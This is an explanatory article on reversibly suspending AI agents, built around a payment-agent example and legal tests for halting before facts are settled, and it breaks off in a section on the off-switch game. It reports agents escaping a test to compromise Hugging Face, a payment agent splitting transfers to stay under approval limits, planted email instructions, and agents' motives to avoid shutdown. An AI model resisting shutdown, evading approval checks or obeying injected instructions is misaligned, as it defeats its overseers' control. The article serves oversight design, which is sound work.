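# Temporary suspension as a last-resort safeguard: how to halt an AI system or a person reversibly

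## What a temporary suspension is

A temporary suspension stops one party from acting for a limited time when waiting for a full inquiry could allow irreversible harm. Medical boards suspend doctors, stock exchanges suspend trading, and aviation authorities ground aircraft. Companies that run AI systems now need a similar power over those systems, especially AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

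Suppose a manufacturer lets such an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices in the firm's email, matches them to purchase orders and instructs the bank. Late one Thursday afternoon, it sends three payments of €180,000 each to an account that nobody in finance recognises, and a fourth is in the queue. A fraudster may have forged the invoices, or planted instructions in an email that the agent followed. The agent may have made a mistake. Or a genuine supplier may have changed its bank, and the message announcing the change is unread in a colleague's inbox. Finding out will take until tomorrow, but the finance manager has only a few minutes before the fourth payment goes out.

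The arrangement is plausible enough to worry the trade press. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), a company that gives an AI access to email, procurement and payment systems can merge decades of separate financial controls into a single identity. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), includes a similar case among six scenarios in which a stop fails. An agent sells off a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

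If the manager halts the agent but intends to let it resume once someone has checked the account, that is a suspension, or pause. Deleting the agent and cancelling its access for good would be a termination. The manager is the halting party and the agent is the halted party, but others could fill either role. The bank's fraud software might stop the payments before any person noticed them. If a clerk had sent the money, the manager might have blocked the clerk's login and sent the clerk home, and would have had similar doubts about whether the evidence justified it.

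That evidence is the trigger, the condition that permits or requires a suspension. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a trigger that OpenAI adopted after its agents escaped a test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes, so they pause it even if they are still unsure. This rule would be too slow to stop an agent that can empty an account in less than thirty minutes.

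Halting the agent may not be enough to reach a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the halted system without further harm. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions that someone has to close. The fourth payment may already be in the bank's evening batch, where shutting down the agent won't stop it. For the manufacturer, a safe state would mean that no new payments go out, the bank holds the queued ones, the record of past payments survives, and a person has the authority to pay anything urgent by hand.

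The manager can make two kinds of error. A suspension is wrongful if the feared harm would not have happened anyway, or if a milder measure would have prevented it. A missed suspension is a failure to suspend when doing so would have prevented serious harm. In Perez's example of the red button beside an escalator, people walk past a trapped rider without pressing it, or somebody presses it for no reason and the sudden stop injures those on board. "Wrongful" describes the outcome and implies no blame. A manager who pauses the agent on good evidence, and learns the next morning that the supplier really had changed banks, has imposed a wrongful suspension but behaved sensibly. A missed suspension is easier to detect because it leaves visible harm, in this case an empty account. When no harm follows a pause, either the pause prevented it or it was never coming. The bank can help settle this by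 looking up who owns the new account, but many cases offer no such check.

### Vetoes and moratoriums

The manager could take the narrower step of vetoing the fourth payment and letting the agent carry on with the day's other invoices. A veto stops one act and leaves the actor free. Most current safeguards on agents work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which lists irreversible actions among those that should wait for human approval, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which asks its user to confirm before it does anything with real-world consequences.

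Vetoes have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny. A veto also depends on the harm being visible in a single act. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, writes that much of the risk from business agents comes from sequences of permitted steps that add up to something nobody authorised. If the payment agent splits €180,000 into twenty payments of €9,000, each may fall below the firm's approval limit.

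A suspension avoids that problem because it rests on a judgement about the actor, so whoever orders it need not have spotted the one bad payment. But it also stops all the good ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the safety of large groups of interacting agents, therefore recommends that authorised overseers be able to stop either an individual action or the agent's whole execution.

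At the other extreme of scale, a moratorium forbids a kind of activity to everyone for policy reasons, whether or not any particular party has given cause for alarm. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a proposed American law, describes a ban on constructing new AI data centres, which it defines by their use, power load and equipment, regardless of how their operators have behaved. The September 2026 proposals to slow the development of the most capable AI are also of this kind. Perez observes that they address how fast capabilities grow, but not how to stop a system already in operation. A country could adopt a moratorium on new models and still have no way to handle the finance manager's case.

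### Two sides of reversibility

Irreversibility enters the case for suspension twice, once as a property of the harm and once as something the suspension itself must avoid.

A suspension is justified only where the harm is irreversible, meaning that no later repair, payment or ruling can undo it. If the firm could be sure of getting its €540,000 back, it could let the agent run while it investigated, then claim the money afterwards. Refunds, damages and corrected ledgers exist for such losses, and they have the advantage of being applied once the facts are known. Money is an odd example of irreversible harm, since courts use it to repair other losses, but it becomes irrecoverable in practice when the recipient moves it on and disappears. The firm then has a valid claim but can't find anyone to pursue. It also can't count on someone else to cover the loss. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell,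 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when an AI agent makes a financial mistake.

Harm therefore often becomes irreversible only after a certain time. The bank may still be able to recall the payments on Thursday afternoon, but perhaps not by Friday noon. The manager needs to stop the outflow by then, but can find out who owns the account later.

The second side is reversibility, which is needed because a party that halts another before the facts are in will sometimes be wrong. The suspension must leave the halted party restorable and must cause no irreversible harm itself. Keeping the halted party restorable is partly a technical matter. In Tallam's scheme, a pause suspends execution and captures the agent's state so that the work can resume from the same point. *Distributional AGI Safety* likewise calls for safe resumption procedures in case the interruption turns out to have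 been unwarranted.

The payment agent shows how easily a pause can fail this test by causing a permanent loss. Suppose the agent also runs the payroll, and Friday is payday. A pause until Monday leaves three hundred people without wages over the weekend, some with rent due, and paying them on Monday does not undo a missed rent payment or a returned direct debit. If the firm has to pay a deposit by midnight to keep an option on a building, the pause makes the option lapse, and a rival takes the site. If the technician halts the agent by killing its process, the agent loses its working record of which invoices it has paid, and when the firm restarts it the next day, it may pay forty suppliers twice.

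Experts on shutting down AI worry about similar losses on a larger scale. In an AFP interview published in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot warned that as institutions build AI into more of their work, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate functions. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity away from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent does not restore the water right away, because the plants need days to recover. The halt is still right in that case, but it does not reach a safe state by itself.

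The argument for suspending early when in doubt is that the halting party can undo a wrongful suspension, but nobody can undo the harm that follows a missed one. This holds only if the pause itself does no permanent damage. Pausing an agent that controls a hospital's oxygen supply might do such damage, so the halting party would have to weigh one grave loss against another with poor information. Longer pauses are also harder to reverse. Almost any business can recover from a ten-minute pause, but a firm may lose its suppliers during a ten-week one.

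### The ladder of milder steps

Because a suspension stops harmless activity along with the harmful, it should come after milder measures, or at least after someone has considered them. The manager can first warn others, by alerting colleagues and calling the supplier while the agent keeps working. The next step is to restrict one function, for example by allowing the agent to pay only known accounts. The manager can also slow the agent down by holding every payment above €10,000 for two hours, which gives the manager time without stopping anything outright.

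Versions of this ladder appear across the literature on AI agents. Bengio and colleagues' version runs from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination, in proportion to the severity of the problem. Tallam names six interventions between allowing an action and denying it: pause, escalate to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll back its effects. Interventions differ in breadth as well as severity. Axios describes a product from the software company Salesforce that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Writing for policymakers in *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji reduce the choice to finding the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident.

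"Last resort" describes a judgement about what would work, so the halting party need not have tried every milder measure first. Restricting the agent to known accounts solves the problem with little disruption if the agent has merely misread an invoice, but it may solve nothing if an attacker is steering the agent, because the attacker can have it replace a known supplier's bank details with new ones. The manager cannot yet tell which is happening, and a phone call to the supplier may go unanswered at twenty to five. Suspension can then be the mildest measure that works, even though it is the first one the manager takes.

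The lower steps also have to be built beforehand. A firm that never built a way to restrict one function can only let the agent run or stop it entirely, so it will probably do too much or too little. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have "no prayer" of making such a system work if they have not decided in advance how to respond.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

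In 2026 the power to stop an AI system, usually called a "kill switch", went from a topic in engineering documents to one in general politics. In June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governed when, or by what standard, officials could use such power. The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face followed. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee at the end of November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and his first example in the statement CFO Dive quoted was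 "executing financial transactions".

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted its development paused. Support for a general pause is little guide to who should be able to halt a particular system. Klaassen and Frazier consider that question dangerously unclear, along with what the switch would shut off and when its use would be justified.

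Thierry Poibeau, of the French research centre CNRS, told AFP in the RTL Today article that the image of an off button for AI is misleading because no single person controls AI as a whole. He accepted that an operator can shut down a specific system if it controls the machines and services that system depends on. In Hall's article, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial". He sees incentives as a greater obstacle, because an owner who shuts a system down loses money and competitive position.

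### Five design questions

The rules for using a local switch may be harder to design than the switch itself. Whoever designs a power to suspend has to settle five questions, the first of which is what should trigger it. They must decide how strong the evidence has to be, who may supply it, and whether it requires the halting party to act or only allows it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A machine may decide faster, but it works from the same incomplete evidence.

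The second question is whether the measure is proportionate, meaning that it suits its aim, is the mildest that works and does less harm than it prevents. The ladder helps identify the mildest measure. Weighing the harms requires an estimate of how much harm the pause will do, which few firms will have made before the day they need it. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily operations.

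Reversibility, the third requirement, means that someone has to save the agent's state and someone has to run the payroll during the suspension.

The fourth question is how the suspension is reviewed. In a post-suspension review, someone other than the halting party examines whether the suspension was justified and should continue. The finance manager is a poor judge of this because he or she has a reason to hope that the account belongs to a fraudster. Review needs resumption conditions, which state what someone must show, and to whom, before the halted party may act again. It may also need an automatic lapse, a rule that ends the suspension on a set date unless the halting party justifies it afresh. Without either, a suspension can become a termination that nobody decided on, because no one has the job of ending it.

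The fifth question is what protects the halted party, and those who depend on it, from coercion, since anyone who can suspend it can also threaten to. For example, the vendor that supplies the payment agent could halt it in the week the manufacturer's contract comes up for renewal, and justify the halt by citing the same unfamiliar account that alarmed the finance manager.

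## Legal tests for halting someone before the facts are settled

Courts have long dealt with the finance manager's problem. Suppose a landowner asks a judge to stop a neighbour from felling a disputed row of oaks, but the trial is months away and the trees will be gone by then. The judge can order the neighbour to wait and decide later who owns them. Regulators do something similar when they suspend a licence before holding a hearing. Judges have had to explain why this is fair to people who may have done nothing wrong, and designers of a power to suspend AI systems can borrow much from their explanations.

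Case law can help a designer choose which considerations belong in a suspension rule, but it can't show how many wrongful or missed suspensions the rule will produce. Opposing lawyers have tried to refute the reasons that survive in case law, often in several courts over decades. But nobody in that process measures results. Courts seldom find out whether the feared harm followed when they refuse to halt an activity, and when they do order a halt, they can't see what would have happened without it.

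### Orders to stop before trial

An American court can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party until the trial ends. The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The U.S. Navy had planned fourteen exercises off southern California to practise finding submarines with active sonar. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the sound injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have completed a full environmental study first. A district court banned the sonar. After an appeals court found the ban too broad, the district court let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions. The Navy fought two of them, which required it to switch off the sonar whenever lookouts spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards of a ship and to cut the sonar's power by 75 per cent in certain water conditions.

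The Supreme Court removed both restrictions. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, held that a plaintiff must establish four things:

- The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, which means winning the case at trial.
- The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
- The balance of hardships between the parties favours the plaintiff.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

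The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the plaintiffs' legal case was strong. Roberts called this standard too lenient. A pretrial injunction restrains someone before anyone has proved them in the wrong, so the Court treats it as an extraordinary remedy and requires a clear showing that the plaintiff is entitled to it. The lower standard would also be too easy to meet, because almost any activity could conceivably do lasting damage and a plaintiff could nearly always show a possibility of harm.

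The Navy won because of the harm the restrictions could do to its training, not because of the stricter standard. The district court had found harm to the animals nearly certain, and the majority was willing to assume that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable injury. But Navy officers testified that each extra shutdown could waste several days of training, and the majority concluded that a poorly trained anti-submarine force would put the fleet at risk. The appeals court had invited the Navy to come back if the restrictions did stop it from training enough crews. Roberts answered that it might be too late by then, since the halt could also do irreparable harm and the Navy did not have to suffer that harm first to prove it.

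Justice Breyer agreed that the evidence did not support the two restrictions. He noted that the predictions of injury to whales and dolphins were based on the exercises as the Navy had first planned them. The Navy had since accepted four of the six restrictions, and nobody had estimated how much more harm the last two would prevent. The finance manager could easily make the same mistake. If the firm has already restricted the payment agent to known accounts, the case for pausing it depends on the harm it could still do under that restriction.

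Justice Ginsburg dissented. She argued that courts had always used a sliding scale, on which a very strong legal case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm, and that the majority had not abolished it. She also took the harm more seriously than the majority did. She read the Navy's own assessment as predicting 564 physical injuries, 436 of them to a species of beaked whale with perhaps as few as 1,121 animals along the west coast. The majority stressed that no injury had been documented in forty years of sonar training in those waters. The four-factor test does not specify how much weight that record deserved, and injuries could have gone unseen because beaked whales spend little time at the surface.

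According to *A Mild Winter* (2013), the Supreme Court relied on general principles in its earlier environmental cases and first endorsed a four-factor test in *Winter*. Judges still have to weigh the factors, which leaves room for prejudice. In *The Law of Vibes*, Cogdill (2024) describes plaintiffs who choose a court because they expect its judge to sympathise with them, and argues that the standard should aim to limit the effect of such biases.

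The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, calls its interim orders provisional measures. It granted them in *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2022). Russia had invaded Ukraine, claiming to be preventing a genocide in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Ukraine asked the Court to declare that claim false and, in the meantime, to order Russia to stop.

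The Court applied five conditions. It needed prima facie jurisdiction, meaning jurisdiction on a first look at the treaty Ukraine relied on. The right Ukraine asserted had to be plausible, and the requested measures had to be linked to that right. There had to be a risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning damage to the right that no final judgment could repair. The matter also had to be urgent, with a real and imminent risk that the damage would occur before the final decision. Eighteen days after Ukraine applied, the Court found all five conditions met and ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations. It did not decide whether Russia had broken the Genocide Convention and left both states free to argue the point later.

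A "plausible" right is easier to show than the likely victory required under *Winter*. But the Court has become more demanding since 2001, when it held in *LaGrand* that its provisional measures are legally binding. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) examined every request for such measures up to the end of 2024 and found that after 2001 the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. In most recent cases, the Court has wanted some evidence that a violation is happening as well as a legal basis for the right. Other changes around 2001 might explain part of the pattern, but it makes sense for judges to ask for more evidence once their orders are binding.

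Critics complain that the Court applies its conditions unevenly. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the Court's flexibility risks arbitrary results, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* points to three recent refusals in which the Court discussed only a few of the conditions. The Court also cannot enforce its orders, and Russia did not stop the war. Even so, a state must obey an interim order, even if it later wins the underlying argument. Saengkrai and Yüksel describe a 2024 judgment in an earlier case between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine failed to prove that Russia's ban on a Crimean Tatar body was discriminatory, but the Court held that Russia had broken a 2017 order by keeping the ban in place.

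### The arithmetic of being wrong

In a 1978 *Harvard Law Review* article, the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that these lists of conditions should serve a single purpose, which is to minimise the expected loss of rights that no later ruling can restore. He reasoned that a judge who decides in haste will sometimes be wrong. Judge Richard Posner expressed the idea as an algebraic formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986).

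Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers, had dropped American Hospital Supply, the world's largest medical distributor, as its exclusive distributor in the United States. The distributor, which held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, obtained an injunction that kept the contract in force until trial. Granting the injunction by mistake might help put the manufacturer, already close to bankruptcy, out of business, but if the court wrongly refused it, the distributor would win damages that the manufacturer couldn't pay.

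Posner reasoned that the judge should compare the cost of the two possible mistakes, each multiplied by its probability. Adapted to a suspension, his rule is to halt if

**P × H1 > (1 − P) × H2**

Here P is the chance that the danger is real, H1 is the loss from not halting when it is real, and H2 is the loss from halting when it is not. Both losses count only irreversible harm, including harm to outsiders, which is how Posner accounted for the public interest.

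Suppose the payment agent still has access to €1 million, and the manager puts the chance of fraud at one in twenty, so P is 0.05. If there is fraud and the agent keeps running, the firm permanently loses the €1 million. If there is no fraud, an overnight pause costs €20,000 in missed discounts and lost orders. The expected loss is 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €50,000 from letting the agent run and 0.95 × €20,000 = €19,000 from pausing it. The manager should therefore pause the agent, even though the payments are nineteen times more likely to be genuine than fraudulent.

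Suppose the pause runs over payday, and the damage to employees who miss their rent raises H2 to 100. The expected loss from pausing becomes 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is more than 50, so the manager should let the agent run. If someone can pay the wages by hand, H2 falls back to 20 and the manager should again pause the agent, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt:

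**P > H2 ÷ (H1 + H2)**

If H2 is 20, the manager can justify a pause when the chance of fraud is at least about 2 per cent. If H2 is 100, the threshold is about 9 per cent, and if the pause would do as much permanent damage as the fraud, it is 50 per cent. Weaker evidence is enough when a pause would do little lasting damage, so a firm that spends money on saving the agent's state and on a manual payroll can act on weaker suspicion.

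The formula had a hostile reception. Judge Swygert noted in dissent that Posner never put numbers into it, and asked who could say what the probability of a mistaken injunction was. He feared that lawyers would use figures to make their arguments look more rigorous and that judges would place false confidence in those figures. Will observed in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* that the Seventh Circuit soon reaffirmed the traditional standards. In her critique, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, Mullenix titled one part "The Short Happy Life of Formula Posner". Posner had presented the formula as an aid to thinking about the familiar factors rather than as a new standard.

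Swygert's objection is weaker in the manager's case than in a contract dispute. A firm that has paid suppliers for years can look up how often unfamiliar accounts turned out to be fraudulent. The manager also only needs to know whether the chance of fraud is above or below about 2 per cent.

The formula is in more serious tension with *Winter*. Posner's P was the chance that the plaintiff would win at trial, which is separate from the likelihood of harm. *Winter* requires both to be likely, but in the manager's case they are largely the same question, whether someone is stealing the money. A test that required likely harm would forbid the pause at a probability of one in twenty, even though the formula would justify it. The stricter test is easier to defend when a court restrains a person or a company against its will with only a rough idea of how much harm the order will do, and a firm has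 less need of it when pausing its own software overnight.

### Waiting for better information

A pause also gives the manager time to find out which of the two possible mistakes to avoid. In a 1974 article on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of such time by considering whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. A developer who waits a year can still build, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If better information will arrive in the meantime, waiting therefore has value even for someone with no aversion to risk. A decision-maker who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving overlooks this value and will build too readily.

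Suppose that, in the manager's example, shutting the agent down permanently would cost the firm 200 if the payments were genuine. The expected cost of termination is then 0.95 × 200 = 190, against 50 for letting the agent run. A manager who considered only those two options would let it run. But an overnight pause that reveals whether the payments are genuine is the best choice. It costs only 19, because the firm can then restart a harmless agent or keep a dangerous one shut down.

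A suspension is hard to justify if nobody investigates during it. If the firm learns nothing overnight, the pause adds 19 to the cost and the manager faces the same decision the next morning. Suppose the manager restarts the agent if the inquiry doesn't settle the matter. The pause is then worthwhile only if the inquiry has more than a 38 per cent chance of settling it, since 19 is 38 per cent of 50.

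New evidence should also be able to end the suspension. Suppose the firm runs a check that detects fraud four times out of five and never raises a false alarm, and the check finds nothing. The probability of fraud falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The expected loss is now about 10 from letting the agent run and almost 20 from pausing it for another night, so the manager should restart it without waiting for proof that nothing was wrong.

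In *Winter*, Ginsburg pointed out that the Navy expected to finish its full environmental study in January 2009, a month after the last of the exercises that the study should have informed. She thought this defeated the purpose of the law, which was to stop agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when they could no longer correct the mistake. The Navy persuaded the majority that lost training could not be recovered either, so the case for waiting was less clear than it would have been if waiting had kept both options open.

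### Can an imagined catastrophe justify any halt?

Because the inequality multiplies P by H1, a large enough imagined loss can outweigh any loss from halting. If H1 is one billion and P is one in a million, their product is 1,000, fifty times the 20 that the firm would lose from a pause. An official or a competitor who wanted to shut down a company's AI system could always describe a way it might destroy civilisation. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by threatening an absurdly large harm.

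Courts mainly require a minimum probability of harm before they order a halt. *Winter* requires that the harm be likely, and the International Court of Justice requires a real and imminent risk. Such a minimum is hard to manipulate, but it is crude because it also rules out action on a well-supported one-in-twenty chance of disaster.

Another reply is to let the company speculate as freely as the official. If the official may suppose that the system will end civilisation, the company may suppose that it will find the drug that stops the next pandemic. Once both sides can invent enormous numbers, they can't settle the dispute by comparing them and have to return to evidence. P should also fall as the claimed harm grows, unless someone can produce evidence for the intermediate steps, because many more things must go wrong for a payment agent to destroy civilisation than for it to lose €180,000.

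The most useful reply is to count only the harm that this particular pause would prevent. The International Court's conditions of urgency and a link to the requested measure lend some support to this approach, as does Breyer's observation about the last two restrictions. If the feared catastrophe would happen in 2040, pausing the payment agent until Friday noon does almost nothing to prevent it, however large it might be, and the inquiry will be over long before then. This approach also prevents anyone from using the same vague fear to renew a pause every day, because the harm from the pauses adds up while each day's inquiry finds nothing.

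A small chance of catastrophe can still justify suspension. If an AI system has copied itself to an outside server, a short pause would be reasonable even if very serious harm is unlikely, because the evidence concerns that particular system and the danger is immediate.

### Suspension first, hearing afterwards

A judge has usually heard from both sides before issuing a preliminary injunction, but officials often suspend people without any hearing. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process limits this power, and the courts have worked out when the hearing can come after the suspension.

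The general test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that it should have given him a full hearing first. The Court disagreed after weighing three factors: how important the benefits were to him; how likely the existing procedure was to make a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help; and what the government would lose by providing them. These factors resemble Posner's inequality but add a useful question, which is whether a further check before the halt would prevent enough mistakes to justify the delay. The finance manager might reasonably spend two minutes calling the supplier before pausing the agent, but not three days auditing it.

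In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because an eligible recipient might have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it considered disabled workers less likely to be destitute. A claimant who won the later hearing also received full retroactive relief, so most of the loss was repairable. But the Court acknowledged that more than a year could pass between the last payment and the final decision.

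The reliability of the evidence that triggers a suspension also matters. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Illinois to revoke the licence of a driver with repeated traffic convictions and offer a full hearing only afterwards. The convictions were already in the official record, so a prior hearing would have corrected few errors while leaving dangerous drivers on the road.

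In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered New York's fifteen-day suspension of John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. The Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing if it had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that he had been at least negligent. But the law set no deadline for the hearing afterwards and gave the racing board up to thirty days after that hearing to decide, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court found this unconstitutional and required a hearing that would begin and end without appreciable delay. According to a separate opinion, a hearing must come while it can still prevent the irreparable harm that a suspension causes.

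In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait. A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of a small bank, for making false statements, and the federal agency that insures bank deposits suspended him. The law entitled him to a hearing within thirty days of asking for one and a decision within sixty days after that. The Court accepted this possible ninety-day delay after considering how much it would hurt Mallen, the government's reason for it, and how likely the suspension was to be mistaken. It gave the indictment heavy weight because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. The Court added that a long enough delay could still become unconstitutional.

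A "prompt" review therefore has no fixed deadline in these cases. It should come sooner if the suspension is short or very damaging, and it can come later if someone independent has already checked the evidence. A committee that meets monthly, for example, is useless for reviewing a payment agent's one-night suspension. Medical regulators use similar reasoning when they suspend a doctor before a full hearing.

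Due process protects people and companies from the state, so a manufacturer does not have to give its own software a hearing. But if a government orders an AI company to withdraw a product, or a cloud provider cuts off the company's agent, the suspension harms someone who can be treated unfairly. The same reasons for a prompt review then apply, even where the constitutional rule does not.

### How far a halt may go

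The due process cases are mostly about timing. Many courts outside the United States control the severity of a measure with a proportionality test, which German administrative courts developed in the nineteenth century as a check on the police. Wordings differ, but a judge normally goes through four steps and stops as soon as the measure fails one of them:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Whoever imposes the measure must have a permissible purpose. Protecting the firm's money would qualify, but pressing a customer to renew a contract would not.
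2. **Suitability.** The measure must be capable of advancing the aim.
3. **Necessity.** No milder measure may achieve the aim equally well.
4. **Balance.** The benefit must justify the harm to those whom the measure affects.

The result of the third step depends heavily on how strictly judges read the word "equally". Restricting the agent to known accounts is milder than pausing it, but slightly less safe. If judges require a milder measure to be exactly as effective, the most severe measure nearly always passes. If they accept one that is almost as effective, they are already weighing harms against benefits, which belongs to the fourth step. Critics of that step doubt that anyone can weigh things as different as safety and liberty on a common scale.

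American judges often reach similar results without using the test. In *Winter*, the appeals court sent back the total ban on sonar because a narrower order might protect the animals, and the Supreme Court suggested that a judge could order the Navy to complete its study without stopping the training. A judge also blocked the government's 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling, finding that officials had not justified so broad a halt.

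The Siracusa Principles (1984) apply these ideas to governments that restrict human rights, including in emergencies. International lawyers wrote them to interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that lets states limit some rights and, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, suspend certain obligations. Unlike the treaty, the Principles do not bind states.

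Under the Principles, a state that limits a right must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, use no more restrictive means than it needs, and bear the burden of justifying the limit. In an emergency, each measure must respond to an actual or imminent danger, not just a feared potential one. The measure's severity, duration and geographical reach must not exceed what the situation strictly requires. The legislature must review the need for the measures promptly and at regular intervals, and people who believe a measure goes too far must have an effective remedy. The state may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life and the right not to be tortured. When the emergency ends, the state must restore all rights in full, examine any lasting consequences and compensate those who suffered injustice.

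Most of these rules suit AI suspensions, because they require the halting party to justify the measure, limit it and plan for its end. The trigger is harder to transfer, because the drafters were thinking of governments that detain people and close newspapers, where a false alarm can do terrible harm and officials have reasons to exaggerate. Applied to the payment agent, a ban on acting against potential danger might forbid a minor pause even when its expected benefits clearly outweigh its harms. The ban is appropriate when a government wants to cut off an AI service that millions of people use to communicate.

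### Paying for a wrongful suspension

Compensation can make a wrongful suspension less damaging. US federal court rules require a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, a sum from which the defendant can claim if the injunction turns out to have been wrongful. A good bond lowers H2 in the inequality by making losses repairable. American Hospital Supply posted a $5 million bond, which was one reason the Seventh Circuit upheld its injunction.

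Posner recognised that the bond limits what the defendant can recover and that the defendant still has to prove each loss. He was not greatly troubled by losses that are hard to measure, since a court is as likely to award too much for them as too little. He worried more that the money might arrive after the company had failed. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction, but Posner doubted that the injunction was the cause, because the company had never asked the trial judge to lift it. Swygert thought that the court might have helped to destroy a business whose value no bond could measure, and he wrote that the company wanted to make surgical supplies rather than live on damages.

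A bond also helps show whether the party asking for a halt believes its own claim. If the vendor that threatens to suspend the manufacturer's agent during contract talks had to deposit €20,000 and forfeit it when its suspicion proved groundless, bluffing would be expensive. A vendor with real evidence of fraud would have much less to fear. But bonds favour halting parties with money. Some American courts therefore ask for only a token sum from environmental groups and others who sue in the public interest, which leaves the halted party with little protection.

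The federal rule exempts the US government from posting security. If the government wrongly halts a company through such an injunction, the company has no bond to claim against, even though officials may have more power to halt it than any private plaintiff.

A plaintiff who acted in good faith can still lose the bond. This is fair to the halted party, but it could discourage justified pauses if the wrong person bore the cost. A finance manager who had to pay personally for every false alarm would soon start letting the fourth payment go through. The firm should bear that cost, since the pause protects its money.

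## Mathematical models of whether an AI accepts being paused

The finance manager's pause works only if the payment agent stops when told to. An ordinary payment agent probably would, but a more capable one might have a reason not to. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when an AI has such a reason and how a designer could remove it. Most of these models treat a shutdown as final, so they are of little use for studying pauses until someone adds the possibility of resuming.

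### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because staying on helps it reach the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent whose goal is to pay every supplier on time, for example, can't do that while it is off.

This motive only matters if the agent knows that people can shut it down and has some means of interfering. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that doesn't know about its off switch and can't reach it, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. An agent with access to email, servers and payment systems may be able to learn that it can be shut down and interfere.

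Researchers dispute how much follows from the argument. Turner and colleagues argued mathematically that agents tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that little can be inferred about how a particular agent will behave from facts about most of the goals it could have had, and that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat. Several of the models below attempt such solutions.

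### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which is worth the average value of U, written E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
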